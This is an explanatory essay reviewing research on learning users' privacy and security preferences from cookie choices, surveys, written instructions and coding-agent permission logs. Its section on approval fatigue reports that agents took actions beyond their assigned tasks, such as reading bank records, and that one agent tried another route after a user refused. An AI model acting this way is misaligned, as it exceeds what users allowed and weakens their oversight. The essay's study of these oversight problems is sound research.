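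Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission in February, asked whether an acceptance rate of 61–65% is too high, given how worried people say they are about privacy. Jin also asked whether people accept because they fear losing convenience, and noted that they still don't know what a site does with their data after they consent. Other studies don't establish what the right acceptance rate is. Farronato and colleagues cite laboratory acceptance rates of 77% and 83% without nudges, but about 44% for Apple's tracking prompt, which discourages sharing.

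Fear of losing convenience would distort the learned values even if people judged the harms correctly. When asked why they accepted cookies, 17.6% of participants said they wanted websites to work well. "Reject all" left essential cookies in place, so some of them may have overestimated what they would lose by rejecting cookies. Among people who chose cookies by category, 83% allowed those for preferences and functionality, and only 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering advertisements. These people are unusual, since only about 3% of choices on the neutral banner were selective. Still, a learner shouldn't infer from "accept all" that someone likes targeted advertising, because she may have clicked it to keep a site working.

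Jin suggests teaching consumers what closing a banner does and how a site's functions depend on consent. Researchers could test both by giving the information to a random half of participants. This would be harder for the harms of tracking because, as with location data, nobody has a reliable figure to give people.

### One choice for the whole browser

A browser-level setting lets people decide once and sends their answer to every site. According to Farronato and colleagues, this would be worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner with a well-understood default. Even discerners would gain, although they could no longer treat sites differently. People's general attitudes seem to matter more than the site, since differences between participants explained far more of the variation in acceptance than differences between sites.

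Most of the gain comes from saving time. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in everyday browsing, or about six and a half minutes a week across 53 sites, which is worth $4 at the average American wage. In the model, a browser that forced everyone to accept cookies, or everyone to reject them, would beat any banner. The result is therefore better evidence of the nuisance of banners than of whether people get the privacy they want. It also assumes that every site would otherwise show a banner, which isn't true in the United States.

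Lin calculates that people would have to value their time at only $3.10 an hour for the best banner to be as good as the browser setting. In the follow-up survey, people would pay an average of $3.37 a month to get the browser setting instead of their preferred banner, but other respondents wanted $23.82 a month to go without it. The model's estimated gain of about $16 a month falls between these two figures, but they differ about sevenfold, so the survey can't confirm the estimate.

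According to Lin's website, a May 2026 version of the study finds that browser-level controls improve welfare 150% more than banning manipulative designs. The October figures give the same percentage, with $6.63 for the browser setting and $2.65 for the neutral banner. But the percentage depends on which level of welfare is set to zero in the model. Measured against the common American banner, the browser setting gains $4.60, more than seven times the neutral banner's $0.62. The same problem affects an earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), which estimated that the best banner would raise welfare by 11% and reduce consent by 17%.

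Jin warns that websites may get around a browser-level choice, as some did after Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people. They could use new pop-ups, or fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its technical details. The setting also needs its own screen, which Farronato and colleagues assume nobody would manipulate. If that assumption held and the screen explained the consequences, an assistant could probably learn more about its user from one considered answer than from 53 hurried clicks.

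### Who ends up in the data

Better wording on a banner doesn't help a learner if the data comes from an unrepresentative group of people. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid for their posts, likes, lists of friends and other data. Participants worked through a list of prices and could then enter their own. The researchers varied the default and whether the listed prices ran from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

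The stated prices were 37–53% lower when the list ran from $0 to $50. They were about 14–21% higher when people had to opt in to selling than when they had to opt out. So a learner that asks people to name a price is still affected by how the screen presents the choice. Low prices also provoked a backlash, raising the share of people who gave extremely high values, or refused to sell at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%. A learner that used only the average would miss this group, because their answers moved in the opposite direction.

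People who were younger, poorer or less educated tended to put a lower price on their data, and the design of the screen also affected them more. A company can therefore make its sample less representative by choosing the screen that collects the most data. Suppose poorer users' prices are spread evenly from $0 to $80, and richer users' from $20 to $100. At an offer of $40, half of the poorer users sell and a quarter of the richer ones do. Suppose a new screen then halves the poorer users' prices but lowers the richer users' by only a fifth. At the same offer, all of the poorer users sell but only 37.5% of the richer ones do, so the ratio between the two rates rises from 2 to about 2.7.

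The new screen can also reduce bias. At an offer of $80, it would persuade everyone in both groups to sell, while the old screen would miss a quarter of the richer users. Lin and Strulov-Shlain find both increases and decreases in bias in their simulations, and for a sample of a fixed size, the screen that gets the most data tends to produce more bias.

This matters when a company assumes that the people who agreed to share their data represent everyone else. An assistant trained on that data would learn mostly from people who wanted little in return for it or whom the consent screen easily swayed. It might then predict that a new user would share her data too, even though people like her had refused and so were missing from the training data.

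## Security warnings, advice and permission prompts

Security experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account and to check each web address before they log in. Most people do little of this. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that the effort of following the advice usually outweighs the benefit to them, whereas experts often conclude that they are lazy or don't understand the danger.

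### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the example of phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's login page to steal passwords. A user can spot many fake pages by reading the web address closely. Suppose this takes her a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. Herley estimates that phishing catches 0.37% of users each year, and assumes that each victim spends ten hours sorting it out. The average user therefore loses

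0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year

Even if reading web addresses stopped phishing completely, it would take 164 times as much of people's time as phishing does. Counting stolen money barely changes this comparison, because Herley puts American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents per user, and banks refund most of it.

Herley argues that experts overrate their advice because they think about the worst case. A phishing victim loses ten hours, which is 270 times the average user's loss. Browser warnings about a website's security certificate are an extreme example. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, because nearly all of them appeared on legitimate sites with a technical error.

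The 0.37% in the phishing estimate includes users who already take some care, so more people might fall for phishing if everyone stopped checking. But about 61% of users would have to fall for it every year before a minute of checking a day was worth the time.

Herley also infers from people's behaviour that they have decided the advice isn't worth the effort. A learner could easily take this argument from revealed preference too far. A user who ignores web addresses has shown only that she minds a minute lost to phishing less than 164 times as much as a minute spent reading them. That is true of nearly everyone, including people who care a great deal about security. She may also never have thought about the tradeoff.

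### Running an unknown program for a cent

Saving effort doesn't explain risky behaviour when the safe choice is to do nothing. In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues paid people to download a program and run it for an hour, without telling them what it did. They advertised the job on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and raised the payment each week for five weeks. At 1, 5 and 10 cents, 20–22% of the people who viewed the job ran the program. The share rose to 36% at 50 cents and 43% at a dollar.

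About half of the downloads requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning, but the warning had no detectable effect. In a follow-up survey of 513 participants, around 70% understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous. Participants from the better-paid weeks rated the danger higher, so the extra money seems to have attracted people who were more aware of the risk.

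Christin and colleagues conclude that users attach no significant economic value to the security of their computers, and the one-cent result appears to support this. Suppose cleaning up an infected computer would take someone $50 worth of time. If she minds that loss as much as any other, she would take the risk for a cent only if she thought the chance of infection was below 1 in 5,000.

But participants had some reason to think the risk was low. They saw a consent form for a research study, and workers on online forums vouched for the job because it paid on time and antivirus software didn't flag it. These were poor reasons, as Christin and colleagues point out, since a criminal could have faked the form and antivirus software can miss new threats. Still, the program was harmless. The results are consistent with participants trusting the job, as well as with participants not caring about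 infection.

Some participants may also have judged the risk to themselves correctly but neglected the risk to others. Criminals often use infected computers to attack other people, and the owner may hardly notice.

### When people know the odds

Researchers can reduce their uncertainty about what people believe by telling them the risk. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, built an imitation online bank and gave participants accounts that could hold up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the chance (1%, 20% or 50%) that a simulated hacker would empty her account. They then offered her two-factor authentication (2FA), which required a code from a text message at each login, and told her what share of attacks it would stop (50% or 90%). Of the 125 people who completed the first round, 107 completed a second.

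Redmiles and colleagues counted 2FA as the right choice if it saved more money than the extra time was worth, valuing time at about $5 an hour. With $5 at stake and a 1% risk, 2FA that stops half of all attacks saves 1% × 50% × $5 = 2.5 cents on average, which is worth 18 seconds. At a 50% risk it saves $1.25, or about 15 minutes.

By this standard, 48% of participants chose correctly in the first round and 58% in the second. In the first round, 63% were right at the highest risk but 33% at the lowest. 2FA was never worth the time at the lowest risk, so the other two-thirds were protecting themselves too much. Their mistake may be smaller than it looks, because the study describes a hacking lottery every evening but counts the risk only once. Over five evenings, 2FA could have saved about 12 cents instead of 2.5.

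Participants turned on 2FA more often when the stated risk was higher or the protection was better. But they also tended to repeat their first choice, which alone explained about 35% of the variation in their second, even though Redmiles and colleagues had reassigned the risks. A learner therefore shouldn't treat a security setting that someone leaves on for a year as a year of separate decisions.

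### Approval fatigue

AI agents have made security decisions a routine part of many programmers' work. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and may ask for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were accepting 93% of permission prompts at the time.

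Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through single prompts by reflex.

The rates alone don't prove this. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user might well approve more than 97% of them. People may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting a different design. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

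Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment. Some may have noticed the command but assumed it was harmless, which it was, because it never ran. Real users might be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also be partly due to who reached 50 prompts, because people who click quickly get through more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would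 replace most prompts.

Developers' accounts also suggest that they pay less attention to permission requests over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests, then surveyed 107 others. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Others approved requests without much thought because they had a deadline.

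### When a quick "yes" is sensible

Suppose a developer needs 10 seconds to read a prompt properly, and her time is worth $60 an hour. Each prompt she reads then costs her about 17 cents. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, she spends about $167 on reading for every danger she meets. Reading a prompt is worthwhile if

p · c · H > cost of reading

where p is the chance that the prompt is dangerous, c is the chance that reading it reveals the danger, and H is the harm she would avoid. If reading always reveals the danger, she should read prompts when H is above $167:

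| What a dangerous command would damage | Harm | Expected saving per prompt read | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposable copy of a project | $5 | Half a cent | Quick "yes" |
| Four hours of unsaved work | $240 | 24 cents | Read |
| A customer database | $50,000 | $50 | Read |

If reading reveals only half of the dangers, the threshold doubles to $333, and if it reveals none, reading is a waste of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompting them. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

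The developer can save time by choosing which prompts to read. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prompts would delete files, send data or use administrator rights, and the one dangerous prompt is always among them. Reading only those 50 costs her $8.33 for each dangerous prompt she meets. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, the kind that selective reading should catch. A tired user may not look long enough to notice which prompts deserve attention.

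A quick "yes" can also be a mistake because the developer misjudges the risk. Suppose a dangerous command would cost her $5,000 and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, but she thinks only one in 100,000 is. She expects reading a prompt to save her 5 cents, so she doesn't bother, although it would save her $5 on average. Experience may not correct her, because she has a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous prompts in her first 500.

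### What an approval log can teach

A log of approvals shows that the developer clicked "yes", but not why. Perhaps she was working on a disposable copy, or thought the danger was negligible. If a learner has data showing that she approved the prompts without reading them, but assumes that she knew the true odds, it will repeat the shopping assistant's mistake. In the example of the $5,000 harm, it would infer that a dollar of harm matters less to her than about 3 cents' worth of her time.

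A learner that assumes she reads every prompt makes a different mistake. If she reads a fraction a of the prompts and approves the rest unread, then

share refused = a × share she would refuse if she read them all

Suppose an agent keeps requesting access to her password file, and she would refuse 90% of these requests if she read them. If she reads only 14% and grants the rest unread, she will refuse about 13%, and the learner will infer that she is happy to grant the other 87%. Once again, the learner can observe only the product of how often she reads a request and how often she refuses one she has read, and it knows neither rate.

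A company could estimate a by planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, and then correct for it. But the correction is sensitive to errors in the estimate. If she reads 5% of the requests and the company thinks she reads 10%, it will conclude that she would refuse 45% of them when the true figure is 90%. People also read some kinds of request more carefully than others, so the company would need a separate estimate for each kind.

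Refusals are more informative than approvals. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. By these figures, a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for an ordinary one. An approval is only about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary command as for a dangerous one, and after 50 prompts the difference almost disappears. These ratios are rough because they compare two different groups of people.

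But a refusal can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who stops an agent from reading her password file may be objecting to that one action, or to anything that requires her password. The agent may then try another way to reach the same goal, and she may feel that it has ignored her.

Standing permissions, like single clicks, can result from fatigue, although they look more like considered preferences. In a small study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Some permissions are also broader than they appear. According to Anthropic, many Claude Code users have a rule that allows any command starting with "python", which in practice allows essentially every command. A user who wrote such a rule to run her tests may not have realised this.

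Experienced users may also supervise agents in ways that an approval log doesn't record. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A learner trained only on their approvals could mistake a change in how they supervise for a greater tolerance of risk.

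Approvals also don't show how worried someone is. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, most of whom were very concerned about agents leaking personal data or secrets. Of those who knew about security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approvals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

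People sometimes approve actions that nobody asked an AI agent to take. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that a human explicitly approved most actions of this kind. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, but their approval doesn't show that they would have requested it.

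For these reasons, Salerno and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals alone as evidence that the user wants it to approve such requests for her. An agent trained to predict permissions from a log of those approvals would learn the effects of her fatigue along with her preferences. It would be more likely to tell the two apart if the log also recorded how long she looked at each prompt, how many she had already answered, and whether the agent was working in an isolated environment.

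People's stated limits can be much stricter than what they approve in practice. In the same survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet 21% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. These were different groups, but the same developer could easily refuse to share her passwords when asked directly and then approve the request when it is the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

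## Asking people what they want: surveys and written instructions

If a developer refuses to share her passwords after thinking it over, but approves a request for them when she is tired, the refusal is probably a better guide to what she wants. An assistant could therefore ask its user what she wants, or have her write instructions, and rely on those instead of her clicks. But her answers can also mislead the assistant, partly because asking a question doesn't correct a false belief. If the shopping customer has never heard of companies reselling location data, she will probably say that it doesn't worry her.

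### Answers that cost nothing

People can overstate what they would pay for something in a survey because they don't have to pay it. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and measure it as the ratio of what people say they would pay to what people actually pay. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 50 papers and found a similar average of 3.2, but the ratios ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. The typical overstatement may be much smaller than the average, since the median ratio in another pooled set of 28 studies was only 1.35, with a long tail of much larger ratios.

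A learner can't correct for this by dividing every stated price by three. List and Gallet found that the bias depends on whether people are buying something or giving it up, whether the good is private or public, and how the researcher asks the question.

Even the right divisor would only let the learner estimate what people would actually pay. Suppose the sale of the customer's location history has a true expected harm of $10, but because of her mistake about fraud she expects only $2. She would really pay $2 to stop the sale, but says $6 in a survey. Dividing by three gives $2, which still includes her mistake. Her survey answer is closer to $10, but only because two errors partly cancel out. Economists call the $6 biased because they treat the actual payment as correct, even though the payment is wrong when people misjudge the choice.

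### General concerns and particular decisions

Many privacy surveys also ask vague questions, such as how concerned people are about online privacy. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) argues that the answers don't contradict people's behaviour, because the answers are about privacy in general, while the behaviour involves judging the risk of giving particular data to a particular recipient. Someone might sell her address to a retailer for a dollar, expecting a few catalogues, but refuse to give it to a stalker. She might also want little privacy for herself and still value other people's right to it.

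Solove discusses a German experiment in which two online shops sold the same DVDs. One shop charged one euro less but required customers' date of birth and monthly income, while the other required only their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 75% said they had a very strong interest in data protection. The experimenters concluded that people were unwilling to pay for privacy. Solove replies that the experiment showed only that people were unwilling to pay to hide their income from a shop, and that European law limited what the shop could do with it.

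In the shopping example's terms, these customers may have given harm a high weight, w, but their perceived harm, ĥ, was low. A general survey question doesn't separate the two either. If we ask someone how concerned she is about fraud, she will probably consider both how bad it would be and how likely it is, so her answer reflects the same product of w and ĥ as her choices do.

More specific questions help, but people still don't always act as their answers suggest. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, cite one study in which people's attitudes to app privacy didn't predict which apps they downloaded, and another in which their stated intentions didn't match what they did.

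Solove thinks attitudes are malleable too, so he doesn't conclude that we should trust surveys over choices. He argues that nobody can learn enough about thousands of organisations to manage their own data well, so giving up is rational. He wants the law to regulate how organisations use data instead. Cofone, who attributes the gap to uncertainty about risk, has more hope for rules that tell people the risks and let them adjust their choices later. If Solove is right that people give up, that is another reason for a learner to distrust their acceptances as evidence of what they want.

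### What people expect after they share data

Researchers can make a question less vague by describing a situation in detail, including what will happen to the data. Martin (2020) did this in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, using four surveys of about 400 people each. Every respondent read 40 short descriptions of imaginary websites and rated how much they trusted each one, from −100 to 100. A computer varied the details at random, which made it harder for respondents to tell which answers would make them look good.

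In one survey, using the data to offer discounts raised trust by 6 points compared with using it for targeted advertising. Selling the data to a tracking company, which would combine it with data on the person's other activities, lowered trust by 49 points. In a separate survey, trust fell by 48 points if a hacker had downloaded the site's records. When a description could include both a sale and a hack, the sale lowered trust by 31 points and the hack by 37.

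Martin concludes that people still expect companies to respect their privacy after they have disclosed data. If so, the customer's tap on "accept" doesn't show that she would approve of everything the shop might do with her location history. The descriptions said that each website "silently" collected information, which may have lowered trust in all of them, but this can't explain the differences between them. A bigger limitation is that participants gave up nothing by distrusting an imaginary website, whereas someone might distrust a real shop and still take its discount.

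Martin therefore added a game with real money. Each player had 30 cents and could keep it or pass it to a partner, described as a website. If the player passed it, the money tripled, and the website either split the 90 cents or kept it all. In the first round, 73% passed the money to a website that showed advertisements without tracking its users. Only 64% did so if the website sold access to its users' behaviour through an advertising network, the same share as for a website that had recently been hacked.

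The difference was barely significant. By the fourth round, when players had already seen how their partner treated them, it had shrunk to 81% against 78%. Players also risked their money rather than their data. The game suggests that tracking makes people suspicious of a company, but it doesn't measure how much they would pay to avoid being tracked.

### People who say they don't mind

Colnago and colleagues looked for the opposite gap, in which people dismiss privacy concerns but still protect themselves. They first asked 60 people what they did to protect their privacy, and compiled a list of 77 behaviours from their answers. They then asked 255 others about ten of these behaviours each. On average, people had done 7.7 of the ten. Three days later, 73 of these people rated 45 statements about privacy, such as "My life is an open book".

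Of those 73 people, 71% had at least one mismatch between what they said and what they did. Just one dismissive answer and one protective act could be enough to count as a mismatch. Only 1% agreed that privacy wasn't important to them. When the researchers left out everyone who objected to being described as unconcerned about privacy, the share with a mismatch fell to 27%.

People's explanations are more useful to a learner than these percentages. For general statements about privacy, participants most often explained that they were less concerned because they had protected themselves. One participant didn't worry about strangers seeing personal information because of the settings already in place. An assistant told only that its user wasn't worried might loosen those settings and remove the reason she felt safe.

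Others were concerned only in certain situations. One participant was usually happy to use public wifi, but not for banking. Another explained, "My attitude reflects my hopes, while my behavior reflects some harsh realities."

Some behaviour that looked protective had nothing to do with privacy. One participant used a second email address to keep things organised, so a learner that took this as a sign of concern about privacy would be wrong. An assistant could avoid both kinds of mistake by asking why someone does something before it changes a setting or applies their choice elsewhere.

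### Surveys about surveillance

Surveys are especially important for questions about public security, because citizens rarely get to decide individually whether the police should watch a crowd. PRISMS, a research project funded by the European Union, interviewed 27,195 people in 27 countries by telephone in 2014. Friedewald, Burgess and colleagues (2017), in *Surveillance, Privacy and Security*, describe how the researchers avoided the words "privacy" and "security", so as not to suggest that people had to choose between them. Interviewers instead described a situation and asked whether the organisation involved should act in this way. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely should") to 5 ("definitely should not"):

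| Situation | Average opposition |
|---|---|
| Cameras that read number plates to catch speeding drivers | 2.17 |
| Government monitoring of visits to terrorist websites | 2.28 |
| Police monitoring of football fans | 2.28 |
| Police monitoring of a demonstration | 2.72 |
| Use of data from smart energy meters to offer extra services | 2.92 |
| Police use of DNA that people gave for medical research | 2.97 |
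| Biometric checks at the entrance to a school | 3.26 |
| A foreign government's mass collection of emails | 3.60 |
| An internet provider's sale of its customers' data | 4.22 |

People's attitudes to surveillance varied with the situation. They accepted a government watching for visits to terrorist websites much more readily than a foreign government collecting emails, although both involve monitoring people online. About 80% opposed internet providers selling data, a practice that Friedewald and colleagues describe as common. A learner that saw these people stay with a provider that sold data might infer that they approved of the sales.

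Small changes in wording didn't always matter. When interviewers said that the provider would sell "your" data instead of its customers' data, opposition rose only from 79.5% to 80.8%. Changing who would be monitored had a larger effect, with 68% supporting police monitoring of football fans but only 54% supporting it for a demonstration. That difference reflects more than framing, because people have a political right to demonstrate, and monitoring could discourage them from using it.

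Vermeersch and De Pauw, who contributed to the same book, tested framing more directly with Flemish students. They described technologies such as smart cameras as a security tool, as a threat to privacy, as both, or neutrally. According to another chapter, the framing affected how people perceived the technology. But the descriptions also contained different information. One mentioned that the cameras could help security staff notice gunshots, and another that staff could listen to conversations. Someone who answered differently after reading about the listening may have been responding sensibly to new information.

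SurPRISE, another European project, consulted citizens at meetings. Friedewald and colleagues report that people who had received extensive information about surveillance technologies still thought them necessary for public security, but also worried about abuse of power, lack of control, and who would be accountable. People had to know about a technology's risks and intrusiveness before they would reject it, so a survey of uninformed citizens could overstate support for it.

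### Whether privacy and security have to trade off

A survey that asks how much privacy people would give up for security assumes that giving up privacy makes them safer. Friedewald and colleagues object that although more surveillance generally reduces privacy, less privacy doesn't necessarily increase security. Protecting personal data is part of online security, and mass surveillance can produce more suspects than the police can investigate.

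Suppose a system monitors 50 million people, of whom 500 are planning an attack. It flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of 495 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is planning an attack. A citizen who hears that the system is 99% accurate may support it because she expects it to prevent far more attacks than it will. Her support, like the customer's choice, depends on both her values and her beliefs.

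*Privacy and Security Perceptions of European Citizens*, an analysis of a pan-European survey, found no significant correlation between how much people value privacy and how much they value security. This counts against the idea that people divide into those who care about privacy and those who care about security. The two could still conflict in a particular decision, just as people have to choose how much to spend on wine and how much on cheese even if liking one is unrelated to liking the other.

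The PRISMS answers suggest that people do weigh privacy against security when they judge a particular measure. In every situation in the table, opposition was higher among people more concerned about privacy and lower among people more concerned about security. *Privacy versus security*, a chapter in a book on data protection law, would keep the trade-off model for spotting potential difficulties with a security technology, but objects to using it to justify a loss of privacy as necessary for safety.

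### Written instructions for an AI agent

People can tell an AI agent what they want in their own words, but they may leave out something important. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent would learn more from a person's past choices than from her instructions.

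Ellis and Huang ran an experiment with 267 participants in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for her. She could look back at her choices as she wrote. Afterwards, she made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent her first 13 choices and another agent her instructions, then compared each agent's decisions with her new choices. Both agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant's bonus could depend on either agent's decisions, so she had a reason to write good instructions.

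| What the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The gap in accuracy between using participants' choices and using their own instructions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a question out of 13. The instructions improved predictions about two-thirds as much as the choices did. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, unless the choices were too easy. When one lottery was clearly better in both, the agent predicted only 68% correctly. Learning from choices didn't require an AI agent, since a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, with random errors like those in the noisily rational model, predicted 75% correctly.

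Participants' difficulty expressing their preferences seems to explain most of the gap. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey this kind of preference. Its instructions were about six times as long as the participants' and mentioned expected value far more often. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own.

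The agent given participants' past choices was more accurate for 46% of them, the agent given their written instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Those who picked the agent with their instructions believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

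An agent that has both a user's instructions and their history must decide what to do when the two conflict. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%, so a user who switches from one model to another might get different decisions from the same instructions and history. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to differences in training. Developers also publish guidance on how their models should treat instructions.

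### When copying a mistake counts as success

Ellis and Huang judge each agent by whether it predicts the participant's later choices. If a participant makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies the mistake scores higher on that choice than one that follows more sensible instructions.

False beliefs about risk were less of a problem in this experiment because participants could see the odds. But many of their choices violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the standard theory says they should pick the same prize both times. Three-quarters of participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind.

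Learning from choices had a larger advantage over written instructions for participants whose choices were more inconsistent. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given the instructions, but only 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Among participants with no inconsistencies, the agent given the choices was not significantly more accurate.

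Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. These people may instead have written down the rule they wanted to follow and then failed to follow it. In that case, the agent with the instructions may have served them better than its score suggests. Researchers could test this by showing participants the decisions on which the two agents disagreed, explaining any inconsistency, and asking which decision they would want.

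The shopping customer is a harder case because she doesn't know the odds. Suppose she writes, "Don't sell my data if I should expect to lose money by it." An assistant that knows the true chance of fraud would refuse the $3 offer. She would accept it herself 73% of the time, so by Ellis and Huang's measure the assistant would be wrong on most of these offers. An assistant that copied her past choices would score much better, but she would lose $7 each time.

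Her instruction avoids the mistake in her choices because she states what she wants and leaves the odds to the assistant. If she had written "Accept anything above $2", she would have built her false belief into the instruction. Most people would probably find it easier to write a price than a principle. So an assistant may do better to ask her how she feels about losing money to fraud and about strangers knowing where she has been, and look up the odds itself.

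## AI agents that predict what a user would permit

An AI agent can ask its user a few questions about what she values, but it can't ask her about every disclosure. Before it sends an email, it may read her inbox, calendar, files and notes from earlier conversations, any of which may contain something she would rather keep private. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that phone permissions suit simpler software. A phone app needs a few kinds of data that are known in advance, such as the user's location, so the phone can ask about each. An agent works out what it needs during the task, and often needs several pieces of data at once. If it asked about all of them, the user would soon start approving requests without reading them.

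Several research groups therefore want agents to predict the user's answer, an idea that began with phones. Early assistants, such as one by Liu and colleagues in 2016, grouped phone users by similar preferences and suggested settings based on each group's profile. Later work, including a 2017 system by Wijesekera and colleagues, also considered the circumstances of a request, such as which app was making it. According to *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025), such assistants needed data from many users and adapted poorly to new settings. Interest in the idea has revived because language models can judge requests for kinds of data that no user has ruled on before.

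An agent could learn to predict what its user would decide if asked, including any mistakes she would make. It could instead try to predict the judgment she would reach if she understood the consequences, or learn a social norm, meaning what most people consider appropriate. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another, and none of the studies so far measures informed judgment directly.

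### Learning from imagined requests

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 Americans online and kept 203. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant, and each answered 20 questions about whether it could share data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could tell the assistant to always share the data, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it.

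The researchers then tried to predict the "always" and "never" answers, using 7,563 of them from 181 participants. They gave a language model some of a participant's other answers, along with her age, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. A second program predicted her answers from those of participants who had answered similarly, and the language model received its more confident predictions as hints.

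The combined system was right 85.1% of the time. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, but an assistant that acted only on those would still have to ask about the other three-quarters. The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer, which participants chose more than half the time. These hesitant preferences are probably harder to predict than firm ones.

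The prediction target in this study is a hypothetical decision. No participant's data was shared, and participants didn't learn what might happen if it were. They may have been more careful than usual, because the study opened with questions about privacy and warned them that the agent could request data it didn't need.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Of the answers in the test, 69.3% were "always share". A program that said yes to everything would therefore have been right more often than Wu and colleagues' system was when it knew none of the participant's past answers:

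| Predictor | Correct overall | Share of "never" requests it would grant | Share of "always" requests it would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to everything | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| The system, with no past answers | 67% | 31% | 34% |
| The system, with answers to 1–4 questions | 78% | 25% | 21% |
| The system, with answers to 4–16 questions | 85% | 15% | 15% |

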